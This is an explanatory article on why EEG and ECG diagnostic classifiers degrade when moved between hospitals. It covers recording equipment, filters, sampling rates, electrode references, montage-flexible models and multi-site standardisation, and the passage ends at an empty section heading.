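# Domain shift between hospitals in EEG and ECG classifiers

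## EEG, ECG and the problem of moving a classifier between hospitals

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest, arms and legs. Both tests are cheap and non-invasive and produce digital files, so researchers have trained many classifiers on the recordings. These programs take in a recording and output a score for one or more diagnoses. Often a classifier is trained on recordings from one group of hospitals and used on patients at another. Amplifiers, patients and diagnostic habits differ between the two groups, and the classifier frequently does worse at the second. Such differences are called domain shift.

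A centre, or site, is a hospital, clinic or laboratory that records patients with its own equipment, staff and routines. Source centres supply the training data, and the target centre is where doctors intend to use the classifier.

### What the recordings contain

An EEG is a set of simultaneous voltage traces, called channels. Technicians usually place the electrodes by the international 10–20 system, a standard map of the scalp. Each voltage is the difference between an electrode and a reference, such as the two ears linked together or the average of all electrodes. The montage is the set of electrodes together with the way their voltages are subtracted. *Deep learning-based EEG analysis to classify normal, mild cognitive impairment, and dementia* (Kim, Youn and Paik, 2023) describes recordings with 19 channels, 200 samples a second and an average length of about 13 minutes, or roughly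 three million numbers per recording.

Neurologists use the EEG mainly for epilepsy, but also to judge the outlook of patients in intensive care. They look for patterns such as brief spikes. Much of the signal the electrodes record does not come from the brain. Obeid and Picone (2016) warn in *The Temple University Hospital EEG Data Corpus* that eye movements are easy to confuse with a spike.

The standard ECG is shorter and more regular than an EEG. It lasts about ten seconds and has twelve leads, each showing the heart's voltage from a different direction. A normal beat has a P wave when the upper chambers activate, then a sharp QRS complex for the lower chambers, then a T wave as the lower chambers recover. At 500 samples a second, the recording is 60,000 numbers. Some of these are redundant, since the voltage in lead II always equals the sum of leads I and III. Doctors use the ECG to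 look for rhythm disorders, blocked conduction, heart attacks, enlarged chambers and the effects of some drugs.

### What a classifier takes in and gives out

Older programs measured features that an engineer had chosen, such as the width of the QRS complex, and then classified the measurements. Many newer ones are neural networks, models with many adjustable parameters, and take the raw signal as input. In *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*, Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) trained one to detect six abnormalities, including atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the outputs match the doctors' labels as closely as possible. The trained network gives a number between 0 and 1 for each abnormality, and someone has to choose a decision threshold, the cut-off above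 which the number counts as a positive.

Suppose a clinic runs a dementia classifier on 1,000 people, 100 of whom have dementia. The counts are invented.

| | Dementia (100) | No dementia (900) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output above the threshold | 80 | 90 |
| Output below the threshold | 20 | 810 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, 810 of 900, or 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 85%. Plain accuracy is higher, at 89%, but a program that labelled everyone healthy would score 90% on it. That program's balanced accuracy would be 50%, which is chance. Uneven groups are normal in medical data. *EEG-Bench* (2025), by Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, is a set of test tasks for EEG models. Its epilepsy task has 1,651 recordings with epilepsy and 390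 without, and balanced accuracy is one of the two main measures.

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen control, and random guessing gives 0.5. The table's 100 patients and 900 controls form 90,000 patient-control pairs, so an AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the patient has the higher score in 81,000 of them.

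The AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks patients, so it does not detect a failure that changes the outputs but keeps their order. Suppose a change of equipment squares every output, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.6 becomes 0.36. The AUROC stays the same, but with a threshold of 0.5, everyone who used to score between 0.5 and about 0.7 now falls below it, and the classifier misses those who are ill. The classifier also loses its calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a calibrated classifier, about 80% of people with an output near 0.8 have the disease. A classifier can therefore keep its AUROC at a new hospital and still be unsafe at its old threshold. Abreu, Paixão and colleagues (2026) make a related point about their own ECG model in *CODE-II*, where they note that measures that depend on a threshold are sensitive to changes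 in prevalence and calibration between datasets.

### Why developers use outside data

Few clinics have enough labelled recordings of their own to train a classifier. The earlier dementia studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed used between 12 and 189 EEGs. Labels are also slow to produce. Khan, Ul Ain and colleagues (2022), in *The NMT Scalp EEG Dataset*, had hospital staff mark each recording as normal or abnormal, passed it to two neurologists, and dropped it if the two disagreed. Such labelling is hardest in low-income countries, where automatic screening would help most. These countries have a median of 0.1 neurological specialists per 100,000 people, according to figures the paper cites.

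Recordings of healthy people can be even scarcer. People come to a hospital because something seems wrong, so a memory clinic may have hundreds of patients on file and almost no healthy people of the same age. Khan and colleagues note that most routine EEGs turn out normal, but a normal recording is a poor substitute for one from a healthy person, because the person recorded usually had some reason to be at the hospital. Researchers can instead use external healthy controls, which are recordings of healthy people made outside the target clinic. The patients then come from one site and the controls from another, so the classifier can learn to distinguish the sites instead of the diagnoses.

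Hospitals around the world perform hundreds of thousands of EEGs a year, but they release very few of them. To build their public collection, Obeid and Picone's team at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia copied archives from more than 1,500 CD-ROMs, matched each EEG to its clinical report and stripped out anything that could identify a patient. Seven datasets recur in work on domain shift:

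- TUAB, a normal-versus-abnormal subset of the Temple collection, has 2,993 EEGs; software took the labels from neurologists' reports and students checked them by hand, according to *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?* (2025).
- NMT has 2,417 EEGs from a military hospital in Rawalpindi, Pakistan, one per person, of which 415 are abnormal.
- CAUEEG, the dataset of Kim and colleagues, has 1,379 EEGs from 1,155 patients at Chung-Ang University Hospital in Seoul, with clinical diagnoses such as mild cognitive impairment and dementia.
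- CHB-MIT, which Guttag (2010) published as the *CHB-MIT Scalp EEG Database*, has long EEGs from 22 young patients in Boston with seizures that drugs did not control.
- PTB-XL, which Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) introduced in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, has about 21,800 ten-second ECGs from Germany, with an unusually large share of healthy records.
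- Chapman has ten-second ECGs from 10,646 patients at Shaoxing People's Hospital in China, and takes its name from the American university of Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who described it in *A 12-lead electrocardiogram database for arrhythmia research covering more than 10,000 patients*.
- CODE, the training data of Ribeiro and colleagues, has over 2.3 million ECGs from a telehealth network in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais; anyone can download a 15% subset.

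### Three ways a hospital can differ

*Towards Domain Generalization for ECG and EEG Classification* (Ballas and Diou, 2023) defines a domain as a collection of recordings X and diagnosis labels Y drawn from one joint distribution P(X,Y). At a particular centre, P(X,Y) is the probability of meeting a person with recording X and diagnosis Y. Domain shift means that P(X,Y) differs between the source and the target.

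The joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(Y) is how common each diagnosis is, and P(X|Y) is what recordings look like given the diagnosis. The classifier estimates P(Y|X), the probability of a diagnosis given the recording. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) adds a third variable, Z, the true state of the body, which no one observes directly. The paper is about scans, but the idea also applies to EEG and ECG, where Z is the actual activity of the brain or heart and X is an imperfect measurement of it. With Z included, we can separately represent changes in the recording process, the mix of patients and the rule that assigns the label.

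Acquisition shift is a change in the recording process, P(X|Z), so that the same heart or brain yields a different file. Suppose a man with a pacemaker has an ECG at two hospitals in the same week. Zheng and colleagues point out that a pacemaker's pulse is too brief for ordinary equipment, which samples 500 to 1,000 times a second, to detect reliably. A hospital with a faster recorder stores a spike before each paced beat, while the other may store none, even though his heart hasn't changed.

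Centres see patients of different ages, at different stages of illness and with different diseases. A difference in how common the diagnoses are is called prevalence shift. Atrial fibrillation appears in 1.8% of the CODE recordings and in about 17% of the Chapman patients. Suppose an ECG has a pattern nine times as common in people with atrial fibrillation as in people without it (an invented figure). By Bayes' rule, the odds of the disease after seeing the ECG are nine times the odds beforehand. That gives a probability of about 65% at Chapman's prevalence and about 14% at CODE's. Because the correct probability for the same recording differs, a classifier calibrated on Chapman would raise far too many alarms in CODE's Brazilian network.

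If only prevalence changes, P(X|Y) stays the same, so the AUROC does too, and developers who know the new prevalence can correct the probabilities fairly easily. According to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on detecting early oesophageal cancer, prevalence shift needs particular care in recalibration, the decision rule and performance assessment. Often, though, patients with the same diagnosis also differ between settings. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model built on hospital admissions and then used in general practice, where people tend to be at an earlier stage of disease. Milder disease leaves weaker traces in the signal, and adjusting for prevalence cannot correct for this.

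Labelling shift is a change in the rule or practice by which a recording receives its diagnosis. A 72-year-old woman with mild cognitive impairment and an unremarkable EEG would be labelled normal in TUAB, where the label describes the tracing, but abnormal in CAUEEG, where it rests on the patient's clinical diagnosis. A classifier trained on one dataset and tested on the other would be marked wrong on cases like hers for correctly following its training labels. Castro and colleagues see no clean statistical fix, and suggest that people may have to recalibrate the labels or redo some by hand.

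The label "abnormal" also has a different causal relationship to the recording in these two datasets. Castro and colleagues propose asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the recording beforehand. For TUAB it could have been, because a neurologist read the tracing. Editing the EEG would not change a dementia diagnosis based on memory tests, because the diagnosis doesn't depend on the signal, which is an effect of the disease. This difference affects which shifts are harmless. Where the label comes from the recording, a change in the patients' ages alone leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, as long as the training data cover the new ages. Where the disease causes the signal, a change in prevalence alters P(Y|X), as in the atrial fibrillation example.

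Several things usually change at once between hospitals, and the numbers alone may not be enough to tell which. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the two hospitals use different monitors, so the same patient produces different readings. Investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution and reweight the training data to match, but this has little effect. Calibrating the measurements would fix the problem. P(Y|X) can also change because of a hidden common cause or because of who gets into the dataset, and each needs a different remedy.

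### New patients and new hospitals

Developers test a classifier on data they kept out of training, but what they keep out varies widely. Some early EEG studies of dementia cut each recording into short segments and spread the segments across the training and test sets, so data from the same person could appear in both. Kim and colleagues criticise this practice. Their own random split of the CAUEEG dementia task kept each recording whole, but 28 people with repeat visits still ended up on both sides of the split.

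Holding out whole patients solves that problem but reveals little about domain shift, because the held-out patients were recorded on the same amplifier, referred through the same routes and labelled under the same rule. Ballas and Diou observe that most earlier work on generalisation in biosignals stopped here, treating each patient as a separate domain while the equipment and population remained much the same. Only data from a centre not used to build the model can expose the other differences, and testing a finished model on such data is called external validation. A good score on new patients from the original hospital is evidence about that hospital's patients, but estimating how the classifier will do at another hospital requires recordings from that hospital or one like it.

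## Differences in recording equipment, electrode layout and sampling rate

EEG and ECG signals pass through electrodes, an amplifier, several filters and an analog-to-digital converter before they are stored. Hospitals make different choices at each stage, which causes acquisition shift. EEG is usually more vulnerable than ECG because its signal is much smaller. Brain rhythms measure tens of microvolts at the scalp, whereas the QRS complex of an ECG measures about a millivolt.

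### Electrodes and amplifiers

Most hospitals use silver–silver chloride electrodes with a conductive gel. Some portable devices use dry electrodes, which are quicker to fit but make poorer contact with the skin. Technicians judge the contact by its impedance (its resistance to alternating current), which they lower by cleaning or lightly abrading the skin.

High electrode impedance hardly affects the signal's amplitude. An amplifier with input impedance Z_in records a fraction Z_in/(Z_in + Z_e) of the voltage under an electrode with impedance Z_e. If Z_in is 10 megaohms, a 5-kilohm gel contact loses 0.05% of the voltage and a 100-kilohm dry contact loses 1%.

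Interference from mains wiring is the bigger problem. The wiring induces a voltage that is nearly equal all over the body, and the amplifier removes most of it by subtracting one electrode's signal from another's. When the two contacts differ in impedance by ΔZ, about V·ΔZ/Z_in remains, where V is the induced voltage and Z_in is the amplifier's input impedance. If V is 10 millivolts and Z_in is 10 megohms, a mismatch of 2 kilohms leaves 2 microvolts of hum, and a mismatch of 20 kilohms leaves 20 microvolts. Twenty microvolts is as large as many brain rhythms but only 2% of a typical QRS complex. A clinic that spends little time on skin preparation may therefore record much noisier EEGs than the source centres but similar ECGs.

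Electrode position affects both EEG and ECG recordings. In an ECG, a chest electrode one rib space too high changes the shape of the QRS complex and T wave. Staff usually put the limb electrodes on the wrists and ankles for a diagnostic ECG but on the torso for exercise tests and continuous monitoring, and the torso placement changes the limb-lead signals.

### Filters and mains interference

A high-pass filter removes slow changes, such as the drift that breathing causes, and a low-pass filter removes fast ones, such as muscle activity. The manufacturer or technician chooses the cutoff frequency of each filter. An EEG laboratory with a high-pass cutoff of 1 Hz loses some of the slowest delta waves (rhythms below 4 Hz), which can be a sign of brain injury, while a laboratory with a cutoff of 0.5 Hz keeps them.

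A high-pass filter can distort the ST segment of an ECG, the normally flat stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. Doctors check whether this segment sits above or below the baseline, because a shift of about 0.1 millivolts can indicate a heart attack or poor blood supply to the heart muscle. A simple high-pass filter subtracts a running average of the signal over roughly the last τ = 1/(2πf) seconds, where f is the cutoff frequency in hertz. Just after the tall QRS complex, this average is still raised, so the subtraction lowers the ST segment by about the area under the QRS complex divided by τ.

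A triangular QRS complex 1 millivolt high and 0.08 seconds wide has an area of 0.04 millivolt-seconds. A high-pass filter with a cutoff of 0.05 Hz, which is usual for diagnostic ECGs, has a time constant τ of 3.2 seconds and lowers the ST segment after this complex by about 0.01 millivolts. At 0.5 Hz, which is common on bedside monitors, τ is 0.32 seconds and the segment falls by about 0.1 millivolts, which could make a healthy person's recording resemble that of someone with heart disease. Digital filters that run over the stored signal both forwards and backwards largely avoid this problem, because they lower the trace equally on both sides of the QRS complex. A low-pass filter with a cutoff of 40 Hz rounds the corners of the QRS complex, lowers its peak and can erase small notches.

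The mains frequency is 60 Hz in the United States, South Korea and Brazil, and 50 Hz in Germany, Pakistan and China. Many recorders have a notch filter that removes a narrow band around the local frequency, but a 60 Hz notch does not remove 50 Hz hum. Even when every hospital filters correctly, a classifier can tell recordings from the two groups of countries apart by whether the gap is at 50 Hz or 60 Hz. A narrow notch can also leave a small ripple after each QRS complex.

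Classifiers rely on the balance of frequencies in their input more for some tasks than for others. Both EEG and ECG are strongest at low frequencies and weaken steadily towards high ones. In *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG*, Bindra and Panwar (2026) flattened this slope in existing recordings without changing the timing of any frequency component. They then gave the altered recordings to classifiers trained on the originals. On TUAB, three standard networks started at a balanced accuracy of about 0.80 and lost between 0.07 and 0.13. On PTB-XL, three ECG networks fell from about 0.86 to between 0.51 and 0.54, close to chance. Networks that distinguish imagined movements of the left and right hand lost almost no accuracy.

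Flattening the whole slope is far harsher than switching from one hospital's filter to another's, so these drops aren't estimates of the loss at a new hospital, but they show that the ECG networks depended heavily on a property that filters alter. Splitting and rebuilding the signal without flattening it made no difference except to BENDR, a foundation model (a large network pretrained on many recordings, usually without diagnoses, and then reused for specific tasks). BENDR fell from 0.78 to 0.50 after this step alone, which should have had a negligible effect.

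*RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for testing seizure detectors, uses milder changes. One detector had an F1 score of 0.57 on unaltered recordings, where F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of alarms that are real seizures). Narrowing the filter band or removing a pair of electrodes changed that score by between −0.13 and +0.01.

### Digitisation and file scaling

The analog-to-digital converter rounds each voltage to the nearest of a fixed number of steps. A 12-bit converter covering a range of ±5 millivolts has 4,096 steps of about 2.4 microvolts. That is fine enough for an ECG, but a 20-microvolt brain rhythm would span only about eight steps. A 16-bit converter over the same range has steps of 0.15 microvolts. Voltages outside the range are recorded as a flat line at the limit, and later processing cannot recover the peaks.

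Most file formats store the signal as whole numbers with a factor for converting them into volts. If the software ignores the factor, or confuses microvolts with millivolts, the waveform keeps its shape but has the wrong amplitude. A network trained on ECGs in millivolts, where a normal QRS complex peaks near 1, might receive a peak near 1,000 if the data are in microvolts.

Developers often remove differences in scale between centres by dividing each recording by its own standard deviation. This also removes real differences in amplitude between patients, such as the unusually tall QRS complexes that are one sign of an enlarged left ventricle. *NOMAD-EEG* (Helwan, Henni and Abou-Abbas, 2026) instead calculates one median and one measure of spread per channel for a whole dataset. This removes a difference in units between centres while keeping the differences between patients, but a new clinic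 needs a batch of its own recordings to calculate these values.

*Robustness of Electroencephalography-Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*, a short conference abstract by Hollenbenders, Maier and Reichenbach, illustrates a trade-off in normalising EEG data. It uses two public datasets with 24 and 34 depressed patients and about 30 healthy controls each, reduced to 13 shared channels. The feature was the strength of the alpha rhythm (roughly 8 to 13 Hz). Normalisation had a marked effect on how well a classifier could tell the two datasets apart, and the abstract concludes that combining them requires normalisation. Unnormalised data worked better for diagnosing depression, but this advantage came from only one of the datasets. With so few patients, it is unclear how far the result extends to other datasets.

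### Sampling rate

A recording file stores voltages without the time of each one, so software has to read the sampling rate from the file's header and account for it. Otherwise the network receives a signal that is sped up or slowed down.

Take a 10 Hz alpha rhythm stored at 250 samples a second. One cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and takes up 25 samples. In the training data of a network built at 500 Hz, 25 samples covered 0.05 seconds, so to this network the cycle looks like part of a 20 Hz rhythm. In general:

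apparent frequency = true frequency × (training rate ÷ file rate)

If a network trained on 500 Hz recordings is given a 250 Hz file without resampling, a 10 Hz rhythm appears at 20 Hz, in the beta band, which some sedatives strengthen. If a network trained at 250 Hz is given a 500 Hz file, the same rhythm appears at 5 Hz. Slowed rhythms like this are common in dementia, so a healthy person could be flagged as ill.

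The same error in an ECG changes both the apparent heart rate and the apparent width of the QRS complex. If a network trained on 500 Hz recordings is given a 250 Hz recording, a heart rate of 60 beats a minute appears as 120, and a 90-millisecond QRS complex appears 45 milliseconds wide. If a network trained at 250 Hz is given a 500 Hz recording, the same complex appears 180 milliseconds wide, well above the usual limit of 120, and could be mistaken for a conduction block. According to *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), such mismatches are surprisingly common, particularly when researchers evaluate EEG foundation models.

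Resampling corrects the timing but cannot restore detail that the recorder never captured. To convert a file from 250 to 500 Hz, software calculates the values that lie between the stored ones, and the 10 Hz rhythm then occupies 50 samples per cycle, as it would in a file recorded at 500 Hz. A file can represent only frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so a 250 Hz recording contains nothing above 125 Hz, and the band from 125 to 250 Hz is still empty after conversion. A classifier can use this empty band to identify the hospital, even though no one would notice it in a plot. Converting every file to the lowest rate removes this clue but discards detail from recorders with higher rates.

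Resampling also cannot undo aliasing. If a recorder samples at 200 Hz without first filtering out frequencies above 100 Hz, a 190 Hz interference signal produces the same samples as a 10 Hz one and can't be distinguished from an alpha rhythm in the recorded file.

Losing high frequencies does not always matter. *RobustSeiz* includes tests that reduce the sampling rate and then restore it, which preserves timing but removes fast components. The detector's F1 did not change after a round trip through 200 or 100 Hz. A round trip through 50 Hz, which removes everything above 25 Hz, lowered F1 by an estimated 0.02, with a confidence interval that included zero. For a seizure detector like this one, a correct time axis is probably much more important than preserving every frequency, but this would not apply to a detector that relied on very fast activity.

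### How the reference changes every channel

Write v_i for the voltage at EEG electrode i and v_r for the voltage at the reference. The channel is the difference between them:

y_i = v_i − v_r

If another hospital uses electrode s as its reference, its channel i is v_i − v_s, which equals y_i − y_s. Every channel therefore changes by the same waveform, y_s, which the first hospital recorded at s.

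The table shows the voltage at four electrodes along the midline of the head, from the front (Fz) to the back (Oz), at one instant. The voltages are invented, and the linked ears are at 6 microvolts.

| Electrode | Voltage (µV) | Minus linked ears | Minus Cz | Minus average of all four | Minus average without Oz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fz | 10 | 4 | −14 | −20 | −12 |
| Cz | 24 | 18 | 0 | −6 | 2 |
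| Pz | 32 | 26 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Oz | 54 | 48 | 30 | 24 | – |

The brain is doing the same thing in every column, yet the Fz channel is positive with one reference and negative with the others. The difference between two neighbouring channels never changes, since Fz minus Cz is −14 throughout. A bipolar channel subtracts one scalp electrode from another in this way, and the common reference cancels:

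(v_i − v_r) − (v_j − v_r) = v_i − v_j

The average reference subtracts the mean of all the electrodes from each one, so every channel depends on which electrodes are present. Losing Oz, for example, can change the value at Cz even though the contact at Cz is fine. Losing electrode k from a set of K adds (v_k − mean)/(K − 1) to each of the others, where v_k is the voltage at electrode k and the mean is over all K electrodes. With 64 electrodes, one loose contact has little effect. The difference between a 19-electrode and a 64-electrode montage is more serious, because the two sets cover the scalp differently and so have different averages.

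If two hospitals use the same scalp electrodes but different references, subtracting the average of the channels removes the original reference and gives v_i − mean(v) at both, where v_i is the potential at electrode i. If the reference is itself a scalp electrode, such as Cz, the average must include its all-zero channel. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe this using matrices in *Reference Coordinates, Output Perturbations, and Information Loss in EEG Decoding*. K electrodes have K − 1 independent voltage differences. Any montage that preserves all of them can be converted exactly to any other that does, and after conversion a fixed classifier gives the same output for both.

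Some common clinical montages don't preserve all the voltage differences between electrodes. The "double banana" has bipolar chains running front to back on the left, on the right and along the midline, but no channel links the three groups. Adding 100 microvolts to every electrode on the left would leave all the channels unchanged. If a hospital exports only these channels, no later calculation can recover the voltage difference between the left and right sides.

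ECG references vary much less than EEG references. Lead I is the left arm minus the right arm, lead II the left leg minus the right arm, and lead III the left leg minus the left arm. The six chest leads all use the average of these three limb electrodes as their reference. The nine measuring electrodes have only eight independent differences, so if a hospital exports leads I and II and the six chest leads, software can calculate the other four exactly. Single-lead point-of-care devices keep only one difference. Swapped cables are a more common problem. Exchanging the two arm electrodes inverts lead I and swaps leads II and III, but doesn't change the chest leads.

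### Tests that change only the reference

Researchers can change the reference of an existing EEG by arithmetic, without recording the patient again. In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) produced three versions of recordings from the Pakistani NMT dataset, with the average, Cz and the linked ears as reference, and used them to test classifiers that separate normal from abnormal recordings. They also used 151 overnight sleep recordings to test classifiers that identify five sleep stages, so chance is 0.20. In these recordings they kept one electrode, C4, and changed what they subtracted from it. The table gives balanced accuracy. Mussabayeva and colleagues fitted simple classifiers on top of BIOT, LaBraM and CBraMod, which are pretrained foundation models.

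| Model | Task | Same reference | Different reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained on average reference only | Normal or abnormal | 0.666 | 0.555 |
| LaBraM | Normal or abnormal | 0.645 | 0.631 |
| BIOT | Normal or abnormal | 0.637 | 0.625 |
| CBraMod | Normal or abnormal | 0.618 | 0.608 |
| BIOT | Sleep stage | 0.560 | 0.529 |
| CBraMod | Sleep stage | 0.487 | 0.410 |
| LaBraM | Sleep stage | 0.456 | 0.439 |

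The network trained on a single reference lost most of its advantage over chance. The foundation models lost only about 0.01 on the same task, but they were not very accurate to begin with. Training on all three references gave an average of 0.681 and a worst case of 0.674, so varying the training data seems to be an easy way to limit the loss, at least for references included in training.

The losses were larger when the reference was associated with the diagnosis. In a separate experiment, Mussabayeva and colleagues trained a classifier on data in which one reference accounted for 60% of the abnormal examples but only about 7% of the normal ones. On 185 held-out recordings, its AUROC was about 0.83 with the association intact and about 0.62 when they reversed the association in the same recordings. A control classifier, trained with no association between reference and diagnosis, scored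 about 0.77 in both tests.

Changing the EEG reference changed the biased classifier's decision for 39% to 45% of recordings, depending on how the underlying network was trained. For one normal recording, the estimated probability of abnormality was 0.76 with the average reference, 0.14 with Cz and 0.19 with linked ears. The control classifier, which had no shortcut, changed its decision for 10% to 14% of recordings.

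The researchers fixed the problem by removing the two directions in the network's internal representation that best separated the three references. The biased classifier then scored about 0.77 under every condition, with no measurable loss in ordinary accuracy. This required every training recording in all three versions, which is easy for references but usually impossible for amplifiers.

Their ECG experiment used 8,888 PTB-XL recordings from two machines at one site, where 82% of the recordings from one machine were normal, compared with 29% from the other. When this association was reversed, the AUROC of a classifier built on the model ECGFounder fell by 0.023 more than that of its control, and the AUROC of one built on CLEF-Small fell by 0.060 more. The corresponding figure was 0.061 for a classifier that received only the patient's age and sex and the year of the recording. The two machines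 had recorded different people in different years, so the experiment cannot isolate an effect of the hardware. Doing so would require recording the same patients on both machines.

Exact conversion to the average reference in principle removes the reference effect entirely, but noise can interfere. Zhou and colleagues trained EEGNet, a small network common in EEG research, to distinguish imagined movements of the left and right hand, and added noise to the channels after re-referencing. They measured disagreement, the share of pairs of references that gave different decisions on the same trial. Converting to the average reference while smoothing between neighbouring electrodes lowered disagreement by 0.144 in one dataset and 0.107 in another, compared with using the channels unchanged. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.044 and 0.050. Exact conversion followed by a fixed amount of smoothing may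 do just as well, since the study found no clear further benefit from the more elaborate method. Real electrode noise enters before re-referencing, which transforms it along with the signal, so exact conversion should handle it better than it handled the artificial noise.

### Missing electrodes and montage-flexible models

Many networks accept only the montage they were trained on. Helwan and colleagues compared how EEG foundation models identify their channels. LaBraM has a learned label for each electrode name and cannot represent other names. BIOT has 18 channel slots. CBraMod accepts any number of channels, but its output depends on their order. Montage-flexible models, such as REVE, LUNA and Helwan and colleagues' own NOMAD-EEG, identify an electrode by its three-dimensional position on the scalp.

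NOMAD-EEG applies the same filters to every electrode along the time axis. Then, for each 20-millisecond step, it mixes the electrodes using attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the signals and on the electrodes' positions. It repeats this in 16 layers. For a simple classifier, it then averages over the electrodes, so the output is the same size for one electrode as for 64. It treats a bipolar channel as if it were located midway between its two electrodes. This is an approximation, because the channel measures the voltage difference between the electrodes, not the voltage at the midpoint.

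Helwan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect depression from all 19 electrodes, then tested it without retraining on recordings with some electrodes removed. For each number of removed electrodes, they chose which ones to remove at random, five times.

| Electrodes available | AUROC (mean) | Balanced accuracy (mean) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 0.942 | 0.832 |
| 14 | 0.919 | 0.826 |
| 10 | 0.919 | 0.774 |
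| 5 | 0.891 | 0.696 |

Using fewer electrodes harmed the classifier's ranking of recordings much less than its decisions. With one set of five electrodes, the AUROC was still 0.877 but the balanced accuracy was 0.501, which is chance level. Averaging over fewer electrodes shifted all the scores relative to the old threshold. A clinic that records with fewer electrodes could recover much of the performance by choosing a new threshold, but it would need labelled patients to do so. The test recordings came from only ten people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

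It is less clear that flexibility makes a model more accurate on an unfamiliar montage. Helwan and colleagues compared how well five models detected the P300, a brain response to a stimulus that the person is attending to, in eight-electrode recordings from 15 young people with autism. NOMAD-EEG had the best AUROC, at 0.718. BIOT's rigid input clearly lowered its accuracy, since it could use only two bipolar pairs and scored near chance, at 0.530. But EEGDM, which also has a fixed list of channels, scored 0.667 with four bipolar pairs, while the flexible REVE scored 0.651 with all eight electrodes. On a 64-electrode task with four kinds of movement, DiffEEG, which converts every recording to a fixed 22-channel layout, had a balanced accuracy of 0.418, above REVE's 0.371 but below NOMAD-EEG's 0.442. EEGDM was also clearly better than NOMAD-EEG at detecting Parkinson's disease from 60 electrodes,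 with an AUROC of 0.795 against 0.684.

Training on more montages did not obviously help either. Helwan and colleagues trained a larger version of NOMAD-EEG on 47 times as much data, covering 38 sets of channels. It was not significantly better than the smaller version on any of ten tasks, and its balanced accuracy on the 64-electrode task was lower, at 0.361. They increased the size of the model and the data together without a matching increase in computing, so the larger model may have needed more training.

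*Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing several models before and after changes to the channels. LUNA's internal representations stayed similar but its accuracy fell, while CBraMod's representations changed but its accuracy held up. REVE was more stable when its final step averaged the electrodes by scalp region than when it used a learned summary of whichever electrodes were present. *LUNA* (2025), which introduced that model, reports weaker performance on an emotion-recognition dataset with an unfamiliar electrode layout. LUNA's pretraining data contained only three main montages, and the model probably relied on the positions it had already encountered.

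### Filling in missing channels

Channel imputation estimates the signals of absent electrodes, so that every recording has the channels a classifier needs. The usual method is interpolation, which takes a weighted sum of the signals from nearby electrodes. Software can expand a 19-electrode recording to 64 channels, but the result still contains only the information in the original 19. If a small seizure focus lies under a missing electrode and its signal hardly reaches the neighbouring electrodes, interpolation will not reveal it.

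A learned method can also draw on patterns from other recordings. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) propose one, IMAC, in *Spatial Imputation Drives Cross-Domain Alignment for EEG Classification*. It places the electrodes on a common 9-by-10 grid and interpolates up to 64 channels. During training, it hides channels at random and learns to reconstruct their internal representations from the others. EEGNet classifies the reconstructed signal.

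Liu and colleagues tested on each dataset after training on all the others. Across four Parkinson's disease datasets, IMAC's mean accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 82.4% for the next best method and about 80% for EEGNet alone. Across five datasets of imagined movement, it was 90.8%, compared with 87.5% for the next best method and about 83% for EEGNet alone. These gains are useful, but they do not measure the benefit of filling in missing electrodes, because the researchers had already cut every Parkinson's dataset to the same 32 channels and every movement dataset to the same 22. Some of the improvement probably comes from other parts of the method. With only the part that separates temporal from spatial patterns, accuracy on the movement task dropped to 82.5%, so the masking and reconstruction clearly contributed something.

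### Agreeing on the recording in advance

Centres that plan a study together can prevent many of these differences. *Standardization of electroencephalography for multi-site, multi-platform and multi-investigator studies* (Farzan, Atluri and colleagues, 2017) describes the approach of the Canadian Biomarker Integration Network in Depression (CAN-BIND), a group of research centres that share EEG data. It recommends agreeing on an impedance limit beforehand, for example 5 kilohms, and keeping to it throughout each recording. Ideally all sites would use the same equipment. Where that is impossible, the paper particularly stresses using the same equipment for patients and controls.

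The site with the most limited equipment determines the minimum number of electrodes and sampling rate for all sites. Other sites can record at that level, or record in more detail for future studies and reduce the data later. However, fitting 128 electrodes takes longer than fitting 19 and may tire participants more. After recording, CAN-BIND converts all files to the same sampling rate, bandwidth, electrodes and reference. Where layouts differ, it matches each electrode to its closest equivalent, which loses some spatial detail. Statistical harmonisation of any remaining differences is a separate step.

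Recordings can differ between sites even when the amplifier, electrodes and sampling rate are identical. Many EEG experiments play a sound or show a picture and study the response over the next few hundred milliseconds, using a marker that the computer writes into the file to show when the stimulus began. Farzan and colleagues measured the delay between the marker and the actual sound on two computers running different versions of Windows, and found it was about 25 milliseconds on one and 49 on the other. For pictures, the delay ranged from 12 to 30 milliseconds, depending mainly on the monitor and on where on the screen the picture appeared. A classifier trained on one setup would therefore find the brain's response at a slightly different time on another. Farzan and colleagues advise each site to measure its delays and store them with the data, together with the make and model of the equipment,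 the time of day, and details such as the participant's sleep, caffeine and medication.

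## Differences in patients and in how they are diagnosed

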